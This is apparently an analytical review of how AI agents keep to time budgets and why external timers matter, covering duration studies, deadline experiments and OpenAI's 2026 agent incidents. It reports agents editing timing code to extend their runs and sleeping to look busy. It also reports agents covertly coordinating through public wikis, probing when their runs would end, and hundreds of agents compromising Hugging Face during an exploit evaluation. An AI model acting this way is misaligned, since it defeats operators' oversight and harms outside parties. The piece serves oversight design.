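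Dharna and colleagues quote the developers as saying that, with the agents of the time, such attempts were "easy to spot and patch". That may be true when someone reads the code changes, but on an unattended run they might go unread until morning. An automatic check could flag edits to timing code, but it would probably miss some and would also flag harmless ones, because many experiments measure their own speed. An external timer works without anyone having to recognise the edit.

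### Limits in the later version

The *Nature* paper also describes a version that starts without a human-written program. A model writes each experiment from scratch, so a limit inside the program would be the model's own to set or leave out. Each experiment may run for at most one hour, half the earlier limit. The system divides its research into four stages, which end under different conditions:

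| Stage | Ends when |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | A basic prototype has run successfully |
| 2. Tuning the settings | Training has stabilised and the experiments have run on at least two datasets |
| 3. Main research | The stage has used up its computing budget |
| 4. Testing which parts of the method matter | The stage has used up its computing budget |

The first two conditions depend on success, so they don't limit time on their own. A prototype that never works would keep the system in stage 1 unless another cap ended it. Stages 3 and 4 are meant to use their whole budget, whereas a healthy run should rarely reach a timeout. A larger budget therefore makes every run longer. Lu and colleagues found that papers scored higher when the system could run more experiments, which gives operators a reason to keep raising the budget.

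The later version also handles failures differently. It keeps its experiments in a branching tree and works on several branches in parallel. If an experiment fails, the system marks it as faulty and may fix it later or develop a more promising branch first. Presumably this applies to timeouts too, so one slow experiment is less likely to use up five attempts in a row, as it could in the original version.

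A whole run can still take much longer than the one-hour limit on each experiment. By default, the system runs up to four experiments at once, and after each main stage it repeats the best one three times with different random starting values, according to codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*. Suppose each stage had a budget of 20 experiments and every experiment took the full hour. Each of the four stages would take five hours, for a total of 20, and the repeats could add as many as four more. Planning, writing and reviewing would take additional time.

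Lu and colleagues report that the whole process typically takes from several hours to over 15 hours, but the main text gives no overall wall-clock limit. Adding one should be fairly simple because, as codepointer shows, a single launcher program starts the phases one after another. An operator could run the launcher in a container and have another machine stop that container after, say, 24 hours. The limit would cover the experiments, their retries and the write-up, and the agent would have no file it could edit to change it.

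## AgentTime: whether agents keep to the time they are given

An outside timer ends a run whether or not the agent cooperates. Many people instead ask the agent to work for an hour, which relies on *duration-following*, an agent's ability to work for as long as someone asks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this ability with requests ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Of the eight earlier evaluations in its comparison, only one measured duration-following, and the budgets in that one were seconds long.

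They also tested *forecasting*, which means predicting how long a task will take, and *retrospection*, which means estimating afterwards how long it took.

### The set-up

The 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and range from multiple-choice science questions to training a small language model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own time limits. Each agent made three fresh attempts at every task, each with a different requested duration. Each duration was typically four times the previous one, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The aim was to give every task one duration that might be too short and one that was longer than the agent needed.

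The researchers changed the task only by adding an instruction at the end to work for the full period and complete the task as well as possible in that time. Agents could check the clock with their normal tools, and the researchers added a clock tool for the two sets of questions that otherwise allowed no tools.

The timer ran outside the agent's container on a monotonic clock, so the agent couldn't change the recorded time. A hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest time requested for its task. For a task with requests of 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, the cutoff was 40 minutes for all three runs, so an agent given 1.25 minutes could run for 32 times that long before being stopped. Forty-one runs reached the cutoff. Agents that stopped early were not told to continue.

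### How closely the agents followed requests

The main experiment used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. A run counts as on time if its length is within 5% of the requested time. The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factor by which runs miss the requested time, so a run that takes twice as long and one that takes half as long both count as 2.

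| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

For a one-hour request, a typical deviation would put Astra's run at about 51 or 71 minutes, and Fable's at about 21 minutes or nearly three hours.

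The last column comes from what the researchers call the within-task slope. Longer requests went to harder tasks, which take longer anyway, so they compared each agent's runs on the same task. The relationship they fitted is roughly:

runtime ∝ request^slope

A slope of 1 means runtime grows in proportion to the requested time, and a slope of 0 means the requested time has no effect. Astra's slope was 0.90, Sol's 0.58 and Fable's 0.24. Asking for 16 times more time multiplies Fable's runtime by 16^0.24, or about 1.9.

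Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, where the median run used 30% of the requested time. It kept to the requested time much better on five benchmarks with open-ended work, such as optimising a program or replicating a research paper, where its slope was 0.77, compared with 0.16 on the other 13. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150, so it stopped early every time but worked longer when asked for more time.

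The 5% band is strict for short requests. A 75-second run has less than four seconds to spare, which may not be enough for one more model reply. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, and about two thirds of them were on a task's shortest request. Sol was late on 91% of the shortest requests but on time for 64% of the longest. The longer requests matter more to a company that runs agents for hours.

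### Swapping the harnesses

Since Fable ran in Claude Code and the others in Codex, the harness might have caused the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. The within-task slopes were:

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

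The model affected the slope far more than the harness did. Moving either model from Claude Code to Codex raised its slope by about 0.15, while replacing Fable with Astra in the same harness raised it by about 0.7. The swapped runs went through a different provider, which may have affected the results slightly. Repeating some of Fable's original runs through that provider changed the slope by only 0.06.

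*Compiled Agency* (2026), a study of coding agents that do research on game-playing AI, similarly concludes that "how long an agent works is predicted mostly by which model it is". The study seems to have inferred each model's usual budget from when it stopped, so it is evidence of how long agents usually work, not of whether they follow instructions.

Fable had difficulty partly because it started counting late. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question in Codex, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then tried to pace itself against the 75 seconds and answered at minute 15. A language model has no internal clock, so a clock tool helps only if the model uses it early enough.

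### On time but not working

An agent can end a run on time without working for all of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs on tasks that involved tools. They counted an agent as working if the result changed in the last fifth of the run or a job the task needed was running. By that rule, Astra was working in 11 of 49 runs. In another 24 it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the remaining 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command.

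Those 14 are 29% of the 49 runs and 9% of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, which include closed-book questions and runs that missed the request. The 29% figure is probably more relevant to somebody who gives Astra a coding task and sees it finish exactly on time. But most of these runs came from three benchmarks, and the figure might be quite different for other work.

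Sol slept in three of 13 such runs. All four of Fable's on-time runs with tools met the working rule, but four runs are too few to draw much of a conclusion. On a science question, Fable had an answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

I wouldn't call the sleeping deceptive. The agent had been told to work for a full hour, but it had nothing left that it considered worth doing and no instructions for that case. The sleeping is still a problem for an operator who assumes that an hour of elapsed time means an hour of work.

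### Whether the extra time helped

Each agent scored the same on the longest request as on the shortest for nearly two thirds of tasks. Scores rose on only 23 to 25% of tasks, although Astra worked about 12 times longer on the long requests. Scores must have fallen on most of the remaining tasks, roughly one in seven or eight. More time rarely makes a result worse, so many of those falls probably reflect chance differences between runs, and some of the rises probably do too.

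Long budgets can still help on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour. The overall results may understate this benefit because almost a quarter of the tasks were exam questions, and many others had pass-or-fail scores that can't improve after a pass.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, found the opposite pattern on 26 engineering tasks with limits of four to 18 hours. All six models they ran at several limits scored higher with more time. They had selected tasks that leading models couldn't yet do well, and the scores measured qualities such as speed or cost, so there was nearly always something left to improve. A company can expect extra hours to help on tasks like these. If the task is to fix one failing test, the agent will more likely spend the extra hours re-checking its work or sleeping.

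The engineering tasks also show how agents treat a deadline rather than a request to fill a period. Agents ended 91% of runs by submitting their work. On average, Astra used 95% of the limit and Fable 5.1 used 65%. The newer Fable 5.2 used 86%, and stayed between 82% and 88% even when Cole and colleagues cut the limit to a 128th of its original length. Fable 5.2 looks far more responsive than Fable 5.1 did in the other study. The tasks may explain part of the improvement, because Fable 5.1 also followed requests much better on open-ended work.

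Stopping before the deadline can be sensible. Cole and colleagues read 720 transcripts of Claude Opus 5.5, which never ran out of time. On four of the five tasks, it looked up its deadline in the first step or two and stopped when it no longer had time to make another change and run a full check. An agent that must save its work before a hard limit should leave a margin like this. On the fifth task, designing an aircraft, Opus usually stopped 15 to 20 minutes after its last permitted test flight, often with hours left, because it could no longer test its changes properly.

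### Forecasts

To test forecasting, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long it would take to do a task. They then compared the estimate with the time the agent took in a separate run that had no requested duration or time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
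| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |

Most of these errors are overestimates, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Astra is good at filling a period that someone else sets but much worse at predicting how long it will need. If it forecasts 60 minutes and is wrong by its typical factor, the run will take either about 21 minutes or nearly three hours.

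The forecasts did rise roughly in proportion to the length of the task, which is an improvement on older models. In a preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for most of a set of programming tasks. Opus looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes.

Sol's error is largely a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, so a company could remove much of the bias by dividing Sol's forecasts by three. However, the company would have to calculate the right divisor from its own tasks. In *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier post from the same project, Sol's forecasts were 9.9 times too high on successful runs. Some of the difference may be because the suite then included 60 questions from one science benchmark, compared with 28 in the later version.

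The agents do seem to distinguish their own speed from a person's. In another preliminary study, Fable 5's time estimates were about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer.

### Estimating time afterwards

Judging elapsed time afterwards was much easier, at least at first. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had lasted. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. They changed little when the researchers disabled all tools or gave the model only a reconstructed transcript.

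The answers became much worse when the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Much of the increase came from short science questions. Without those, the errors were 1.7 for Sol, 2.0 for Fable and 1.4 for Astra. The researchers also removed the models' hidden reasoning at the same stage, so the missing time cues may not account for the whole change.

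The agents apparently work out how long a run took from records such as file dates and test reports. Many searched their own transcripts for clock readings. A harness that summarizes old parts of a conversation may delete those records, so it would make sense for the supervisor to add the elapsed time to each summary.

Agents may also copy one another's mistakes. According to *your agents are not time aware*, after agents in AI Village, a shared computer environment, saw another agent's estimate of elapsed time, their next guess fell within two minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent claimed more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed, and two others repeated the figure. Checking one clock is therefore better than asking several agents for the time.

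### An earlier study of models without a clock

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, had asked similar questions in April, mostly about single replies that took between one and 90 seconds. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Garikaparthi | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 68 short tasks, plus six with tools | 222, mostly with tools |
| Models | GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models | Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
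| Time information | None supplied for single replies | Clock and transcript |
| Forecasts | Too high for the two OpenAI models | Mostly too high for all three |
| Estimates afterwards | Poor | Close, until the researchers removed time cues |
| Working for a requested period | Not tested | Tested |

GPT-5's median forecast was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. The two open models usually forecast too little time, and their forecasts were not reliably related to actual durations. After finishing tasks that took eight seconds, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 42.

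Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task with the harder label was actually faster, and GPT-5 was right about only two of them. He takes this as evidence that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. That is plausible, but the two tasks in some pairs differed by well under a second, and GPT-4o got about half of the 11 right.

He reports that forecasts were also off by a factor of five to ten on the six tasks with tools, which is true of most of GPT-5's forecasts. GPT-4o's were 11 and 15 times too high on two tasks that it ended within 12 seconds. On the other four, its forecasts ranged from less than half the actual time to twice as long. All four runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a ten-minute timeout ended them. If so, it is more worrying that GPT-4o afterwards estimated such a run at 30 seconds, because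 an agent that believes it has just started has no reason to save its work.

Garikaparthi concludes that the problem is architectural and that external timestamps alone won't solve it. I doubt this holds in practice, given the later results. Models may well lack their own sense of time, but agents with a transcript full of timestamps estimated elapsed time quite accurately, and Astra could use a clock to stop close to the requested minute. Both studies agree that a model without such records can't reliably tell how long it has been working.

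### Limits of the evidence

The results on duration-following cover three agents from two companies, all at their highest reasoning setting. Each agent ran each task once per request, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single task. Repeating everything would have been expensive, since the duration-following runs alone took about 1,700 agent-hours and the whole study cost roughly $93,000, counting model use at list prices.

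Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so the study provides fairly little evidence about agents that work for days. Runtime also depends on how fast the provider serves the model, so an agent might overrun on a busy evening and keep to the same request the next morning.

Every request used the same wording, which asked the agent to work for a set period, whereas a time budget normally sets a maximum. An agent that finishes building in 20 minutes is within a 60-minute budget, but this test would count it as early. If only overruns of more than 5% count as failures, the agents' results are much closer. Astra failed on 34% of requests, Fable on 41% and Sol on 48%. Fable did better than Sol by this measure, although it was on time only a tenth as often. Agents told to stop within an hour might exceed it less often than agents told to work for the full hour, but this experiment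 didn't test that.

### A budget in the instructions and a timer outside

Even the best of the three agents exceeded its time budget by more than 5% on a third of its requests, so a budget given only as an instruction is at most a soft limit. It also cannot stop a command that hangs. Garikaparthi recommends system-level timeouts instead of relying on the model to regulate itself.

Telling an agent when to stop can still help it finish before the outside timer stops it. Suppose the supervisor ends the building phase at 60 minutes. If the company tells Astra to stop after 50 and Astra runs over by 15%, it finishes at about minute 57, before the cutoff. With Fable 5.1, the company shouldn't count on the instruction having much effect, especially on a task with a definite end. It would do better to base the hard limit on the lengths of past runs and have the harness save progress during the run.

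If an agent is told to "work for 60 minutes" and finishes after 20, it has a reason to sleep for the other 40, which would delay testing and waste money on an idle machine. A long sleep could also trigger a five-minute stall timeout like Symphony's, and the orchestrator would then restart a phase that was already complete. It is safer to ask the agent to take up to 60 minutes, stop when it has finished, and report that it has finished.

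Agents that are better at keeping to a given time could also be harder to supervise, since the same skill might help them work out when their runs will end. Some of OpenAI's agents apparently tried to do this in 2026. An outside timer works the same way whether or not the agent has this skill.

A timer can't make an agent use its time well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents 120 hours to answer a research question and let them see how much time remained. Agents in earlier trials had stopped exploring too soon, so the researchers blocked the agents from writing their papers for the first 48 hours, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

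## Deadline experiments: whether telling an agent the time changes what it does

A soft limit is useful only if the agent responds sensibly to the warning. Orchestrators such as GSD, which tells the model to wrap up, are built on the assumption that it will. Several experiments have tested parts of this assumption, mostly on tasks that take seconds or minutes.

Most of the experiments are about warnings to the agent, which help only if they change what the agent does next. A person can also be warned that the run will probably not finish, but that warning has to come early enough, and be right often enough, to be worth acting on.

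### Negotiating against a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, such as salary, starting date and vacation, and each had a private table showing what every outcome was worth to it. An agent could accept the latest offer, make a new one, or walk away and take an alternative.

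Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the researchers deducted time for every message at 150 words a minute, and told the agents so. A 90-word message therefore used up 36 seconds, plus the time the model took to write it.

Some pairs learned only the total time, at the start, and had no clock. Others also saw the remaining time at every turn, for example "137 seconds left". These are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations per condition at each limit:

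| Time limit | Total time stated once | Remaining time shown every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

The countdown hardly changed the offers, but it made the agents more willing to accept them. For an equally generous offer under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown than without it. Even so, two thirds of the pairs with a countdown ran out of time or walked away.

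When the limit was a number of messages, from five to nine, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. In the five negotiations that failed, an agent deliberately chose its alternative to a deal.

The pairs with a time limit had time for enough messages to reach agreement. Those without a countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average, while five were nearly always enough under the strictest message limit. Messages are probably easier to budget than seconds because a model can count them in the transcript, and each counts as one regardless of length. To budget seconds, the model has to estimate how long every message took, including its own writing time, which it can't observe. Long messages also take more time than short ones. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a message limit also changes which strategies make sense, so the comparison doesn't isolate the ability to keep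 time.

A supervisor might be able to use this by converting minutes into steps. If the test suite takes eight minutes and the building phase has 20 minutes left, the supervisor could warn the agent that it has time for two more test runs. None of these experiments tested this, but it would spare the agent a calculation it may get wrong.

### How to word the warning

In another version of the negotiation, each turn began with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, without saying how much time was left. Pairs that saw this reminder reached more deals overall than pairs that saw the countdown. Not knowing the exact time was therefore only part of the problem, and the agents also needed prompting to settle.

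In May 2026, the researchers tried two more variants. One repeated the total time at every turn. The other told the agents to calculate the elapsed time before each message from the number of words so far. The table shows how many percentage points each variant added to the share of deals, compared with stating the total once. Results had drifted since the original experiment, so each variant has its own countdown for comparison.

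| Model | Repeating the total | Countdown, same batch | Calculating the time | Countdown, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +28.0 | +12.4 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +20.7 | +34.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | +9.0 | −2.0 | +19.0 |

Repeating the total did little, so an instruction such as "you have 60 minutes" is unlikely to work much better if the harness keeps repeating it. The effect of having to calculate the time depended on the model. In a further test of GPT-5-mini without the deduction for speech, at least 95% of pairs reached a deal when they knew only the total. When they also had to calculate the time, the share fell to 21% at the shortest limit and 60% at the longest.

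Reasoning also takes time. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each message, so it sent only two or three messages per negotiation and rarely reached a deal, with or without a countdown.

The countdown had a statistically reliable effect in five of the ten model configurations in the main experiment. It made no difference to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in any condition, so its results can't show whether the countdown matters. All of these models are older than the ones in AgentTime, and newer ones may respond differently.

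### When tools take most of the time

In a negotiation, nearly all the time goes into messages. A coding agent also waits for its tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total as:

total time = time spent generating text + time spent waiting for tools

Suppose a model needs 30 seconds to write each step. If every step ends with an eight-minute test, a 60-minute phase has room for about seven steps. If the test takes five seconds, there is room for about a hundred. The model might write the same amount of text per step either way, so a token budget wouldn't show the difference. An agent with only seven steps should think more carefully before each one than an agent with a hundred, which has room to experiment.

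The best model for a given time budget can depend on how slow the tools are. Ma and colleagues showed this with text adventure games and six versions of the open model Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In one game without tool delays, a version with 8 billion parameters beat both larger ones at budgets of 50 to 120 seconds because its speed let it take more actions. When each action took about 50 seconds, all versions took a similar number of actions and the largest played best.

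They also tested whether models could speed up. They measured how long each model took to answer a question without a limit, then gave it three quarters of that time and a timer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each finished a third of the questions on time. DeepSeek consulted the timer on every question, so checking the time was not enough to make it finish sooner.

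The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to keep to its budget. They started with worked solutions that met their time limits, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A late answer scored 0, a wrong answer on time scored 0.1, and a correct answer on time scored between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on how much of the budget it used.

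| Test, at three quarters of the usual time | On time, before and after training | Correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 30% → 53% | 27% → 33% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36% → 52% | 20% → 36% |
| MATH (school competition mathematics) | 48% → 56% | 42% → 52% |

Training helped, but the model still missed nearly half of its deadlines. The percentages suggest that AIME had only 30 questions, so the improvement there amounts to about seven more answers on time. Training on the worked solutions alone had raised the AIME figure to 47%, but it fell back to 33% after the researchers added ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignored time. A model can apparently lose much of its ability to meet deadlines when later training rewards only correct answers.

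The scoring could also teach a model to wait unnecessarily, because a correct answer scored 0.88 halfway through the time limit and 1.0 at the last moment. Astra waited in this way when it slept until its time was up. The published examples don't show the trained model doing this. In one, it answered a geometry question after 1.4 of its 5.3 seconds.

The budget in that example was also short, and another published example allowed 48 seconds for a whole game. Delays made some games longer, but the delays were simulated, and a game of 30 actions at 50 seconds each would still take only 25 minutes.

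### Noticing that time has passed

An agent also has to notice when its information has gone out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents call a tool again when a person would want them to, given how long ago they last used it. For example, an agent may need to check a weather forecast again after a day, but not after a minute. In one setting, every message starts with a timestamp. In another, the system states the elapsed time directly, so the model doesn't have to subtract. Sehgal and colleagues describe the finding as agents failing to recognise stale information.

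This matters for runs that wait overnight for approval. By morning, the test results in the transcript are hours old, and a colleague may have changed the code since. A supervisor that resumes the run could tell the agent how long it was paused and have it rerun the tests, rather than rely on it to compare two timestamps.

### A budget counter for coding agents

Of these experiments, the one most like a soft limit in a real coding agent counts tool calls instead of minutes. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Budget Tracker that adds a note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. It also gives the model advice for each stage at the start. For web searches, the advice is to explore widely while at least 70% of the budget remains, and to make only essential calls once less than 10% is left.

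They tested it on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| Limit on tool calls | Solved without the tracker | Solved with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | Not reported |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

At a limit of 50 calls, agents with and without the tracker both used about 46 on average. Many of the agents without it probably hit the limit before they finished a fix. That would also explain why the tracker helped less at a limit of 70, where fewer runs would have been cut off. Agents with the tracker achieved slightly more at a limit of 50 than agents without it did at 60.

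This is good evidence that a coding agent can use information about its remaining budget. It doesn't show that a single warning near the end would work as well, because the agents saw the count throughout and could plan around it from the first call. Some of the gain may also have come from the advice. Tool calls are also easier to budget than minutes, for the same reason that messages are.

The tracker also addresses the opposite problem, an agent that stops too soon. In web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches per question when it was allowed 100. Adding the tracker raised its accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. A larger system called BATS, which also plans and checks answers according to the remaining budget, reached 24.6% but made about 87 searches per question. Such a counter can therefore lead an agent to use all the searches it has left, which is a risk for an operator who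 wants shorter runs.

### Whether an agent can warn a person

An agent could also warn its operator that it is unlikely to finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, software problems from SWE-bench, and managing a simulated warehouse. Most of the budgets were in tokens or turns. The warehouse task also had a time limit, but it was measured in simulated weeks.

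The researchers first recorded the models working without a budget. They then replayed each recording up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used. Warnings became common only in the last fifth of the budget. If the same pattern held for time, the operator of a six-hour run would typically be warned with at most 72 minutes left.

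Being good at the task didn't make a model good at estimating. Opus 4.7 solved the most software problems, but its estimated ranges contained the true figure only 30% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

These errors are the opposite of those in AgentTime, where agents mostly overestimated how much time they would need. The difference may arise because the studies used different models and tasks. A model might also underestimate how much text it will write while overestimating how long each page takes. Either way, a company can't apply a correction for one kind of budget to the other.

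Late as they often were, the warnings had some value. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each run the first time the model declared it hopeless:

| Model | Failing runs stopped | Tokens saved on failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
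| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The last column is the share of checks during successful runs at which the model wrongly gave up. The savings are larger than such late warnings would suggest, probably because a single early alarm was enough to stop a run, even if the model would have reversed its assessment a turn later. The rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

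False alarms could do much more harm in a long run. If each check had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, a run with 50 checks would have a 78% chance of at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in particular runs, which would lower that chance. A supervisor could still limit the harm by waiting for two alarms in a row, or by notifying the operator instead of stopping the run.

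Fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on the simpler question, whether it could still finish the puzzle, from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, its estimated ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36% of their score on another, so a company would probably have to train a model on its own kind of work.

It may be easier to have the supervisor message the operator whenever a run lasts longer than 95% of past successful runs. This will sometimes flag a slow run that is going well, but it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of its own chances.

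Lin and colleagues tested how good the warnings were. The models made their estimates on recordings, so nobody received an alarm during a run. They did not test whether an operator who received one would make a good decision.

### From minutes to hours

Wrapping up is probably harder for a coding agent than the negotiation results suggest. A negotiator can finish by accepting an offer in one message, but a coding agent may have to undo a half-finished change, run the tests, save the code and write a note.

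Most of these experiments also gave the agent the time at every turn, whereas an orchestrator may send only one warning, which can get lost when the harness condenses the conversation. Repeating the remaining time after each tool result adds little overhead and is closer to what the experiments tested. Urgent wording is better kept for the end. A negotiator loses little by settling early, but an agent told to "act with urgency" from the first minute of an eight-hour run may skip tests it had time to run.

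The newer agents in OWE-Bench usually submitted their work before the deadline, which is somewhat encouraging. This shows that they can finish in time when they know the deadline, but not how much more a late warning would help.

A company could test this on its own agents by sending the warning at minute 48 of the 60-minute building phase in a random half of the runs that get that far, and stopping all of them at minute 60. It would then compare how many runs in each half ended with saved code that passes the tests. If the warning helped as much as the Budget Tracker did at 50 calls, about 110 runs in each half would usually be enough to detect the effect. Detecting an effect as small as the one at 70 calls would take about 700 in each half.

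## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents: what continues after a run ends

Warnings and hard limits apply to one run at a time, on the assumption that the work stops when the run does. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents left information where other agents could find it, and the work continued after some agents had stopped. The first took place on public wikis, and the second ended in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

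### Deadlines of seconds and activity for weeks

According to TechSpot, agents made 14,666 edits under 3,103 names between 11 May and 2 July, mostly on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. The researchers who discovered the edits believe the agents were working on timed web-lookup tasks with several rounds of questions. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* gives the deadlines as a few seconds per answer, but it is a company blog post and so a fairly weak source.

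Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, infers from the messages that the agents left each other answers so that they could finish in time. If so, the deadlines may have encouraged the sharing, because an agent with only seconds to look up a statistic benefits a lot if an earlier agent has already written it on a page.

The activity lasted 52 days. It peaked in the week from 16 June, with about 13,000 edits, and fell to zero on 22 June. One more burst, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July. A moderator had been deleting pages since early June, but agents made backup copies and told others where to find them. According to a reader's comment on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026), some agents also tried to find out when their runs would end.

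Von Arx and colleagues attribute the agents to OpenAI on circumstantial evidence. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to the company. Reuters also cited two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it and described it as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions, but did not say when it had found out. The European Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but has not said when it arrived.

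It is therefore fairly well established that these were OpenAI's agents, but that OpenAI shut them down in June remains an inference. The activity may also have lasted longer than 52 days. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found more sites, and Fortune (2026) quotes one of the original researchers as saying that the new findings point to activity before and after the period in their report.

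### The Hugging Face intrusion

The second incident began in an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it didn't plan to release. There are two main accounts. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research: Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Together they give this timeline:

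| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity takes down a shared server. OpenAI finds that agents have compromised it and replaces it, which erases their messages |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a message board on the new server |
| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches new batches of agents, and many find the board |
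| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents caused it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert and starts to stop the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and begins containment |

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

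On 27 June, staff noticed the activity, investigated it and decided to let the evaluation continue. A hard limit on the evaluation would not have depended on their judgement. But stopping that day might only have postponed the problem. OpenAI paused the cyber evaluations in early July and replaced the server, yet agents had a new message board about 19 hours after the first new runs began.

Neither OpenAI's report nor the investigators' account states a time limit for each run. OpenAI mentions only a range of reasoning tokens. Wijk and colleagues say that some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days, but OpenAI redacted the sizes of those budgets.

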